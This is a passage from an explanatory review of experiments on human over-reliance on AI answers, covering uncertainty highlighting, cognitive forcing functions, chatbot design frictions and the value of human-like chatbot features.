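In a newer experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw uncertainty shown as a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

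Highlighting raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and people accepted more of both its right and its wrong answers. The diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, even though they were less confident in their own answers. Perhaps the scores made a separate check seem unnecessary. None of the displays made people more accurate.

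The study can't show whether the level of detail caused these differences, since the displays also looked different and calculated uncertainty in different ways. A further weakness of word-by-word scores is that they measure how likely the model was to produce a word, not whether the sentence is true. A word can have a low probability merely because several synonyms would also fit.

### Making people think first

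Explanations and hedges help only if people take them in. *Cognitive forcing functions* are meant to ensure this by making users stop and think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in an experiment. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, and a substitute for it, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on their group.

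When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who were shown its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people whom forcing functions made stop and think first. The forcing functions also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But 49% of people who had no AI picked it, so the forcing functions reduced over-reliance without eliminating it. Across all the meals, they made no significant difference to accuracy, probably because people lost about as much by rejecting good suggestions as they gained by rejecting bad ones.

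The forcing functions also had drawbacks. Participants rated these versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. A 30-second wait per question would add ten minutes to a day with 20 questions. The forcing functions also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got the whole decision right 11% of the time with a forcing function and 2% without one. For other people, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

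Later tests with language models have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify a plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. The study is relevant to agents because users seem to read plans more carefully than permission prompts.

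People who answered the question about assumptions missed fewer errors than those who answered the what-if question, but they did not do significantly better than those who answered neither. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group without questions. According to the paper's abstract, however, the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

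Extra effort can have benefits besides catching errors. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six obstacles into a chatbot for short writing tasks. One required a prompt of at least 20 words, another made users draft their own answer before they saw the chatbot's, and a third hid the reply unless they held down four keys at once. All six increased the 24 participants' workload and the time they took, but also their sense that the writing was their own. The researchers did not test whether participants noticed more mistakes.

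*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, reports that feedback about their own thinking led people to hand less work to a language model. The feedback did not make them significantly better at predicting their test scores or telling which of their answers were right. Such feedback can evidently change how much people use AI without improving their judgement of when they need it.

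These methods add time to every answer, so they make more sense when a mistake would be serious. A user may accept a 30-second wait before an agent deletes 2,300 messages, but she would soon stop using a chatbot that made her wait for every recipe.

### What to keep of human-like design

Some critics want chatbots to be less human-like, so that people are less inclined to see a mind in them. The experiments give only weak support for doing this everywhere. The companion video raised the capacities people attributed to language models but did not increase people's reliance on Theta, and most earlier experiments involving money or decisions found no detectable effect of human-like features.

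Chen and colleagues acknowledge that human-like design can also make AI systems more approachable, but they warn that it may lead to over-reliance and emotional dependence. They did not test the benefit, but some people might need it. A person who has trouble typing can speak to a chatbot. Someone confused by a benefits form can ask about it in ordinary language, and ask again if the first answer doesn't help. A nervous student may ask a friendly AI tutor a basic question that she wouldn't ask in class.

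Some of the remedies depend on human-like language. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "I'm not sure" had a stronger effect than "It's not clear", and it did not make the engine seem more human. Of the participants who saw the first-person version, 21% attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal one. Banning the word "I" would remove the wording that worked best. One of Chen and Gero's designs replied only with questions, as a human tutor might, so that users had to work out the answer themselves.

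Chatbots have less reason to claim feelings, since seeming to share the user's emotions didn't clearly increase trust in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. A chatbot that helps with homework or forms needs to work out what the user is stuck on, which it can do without claiming to share her frustration.
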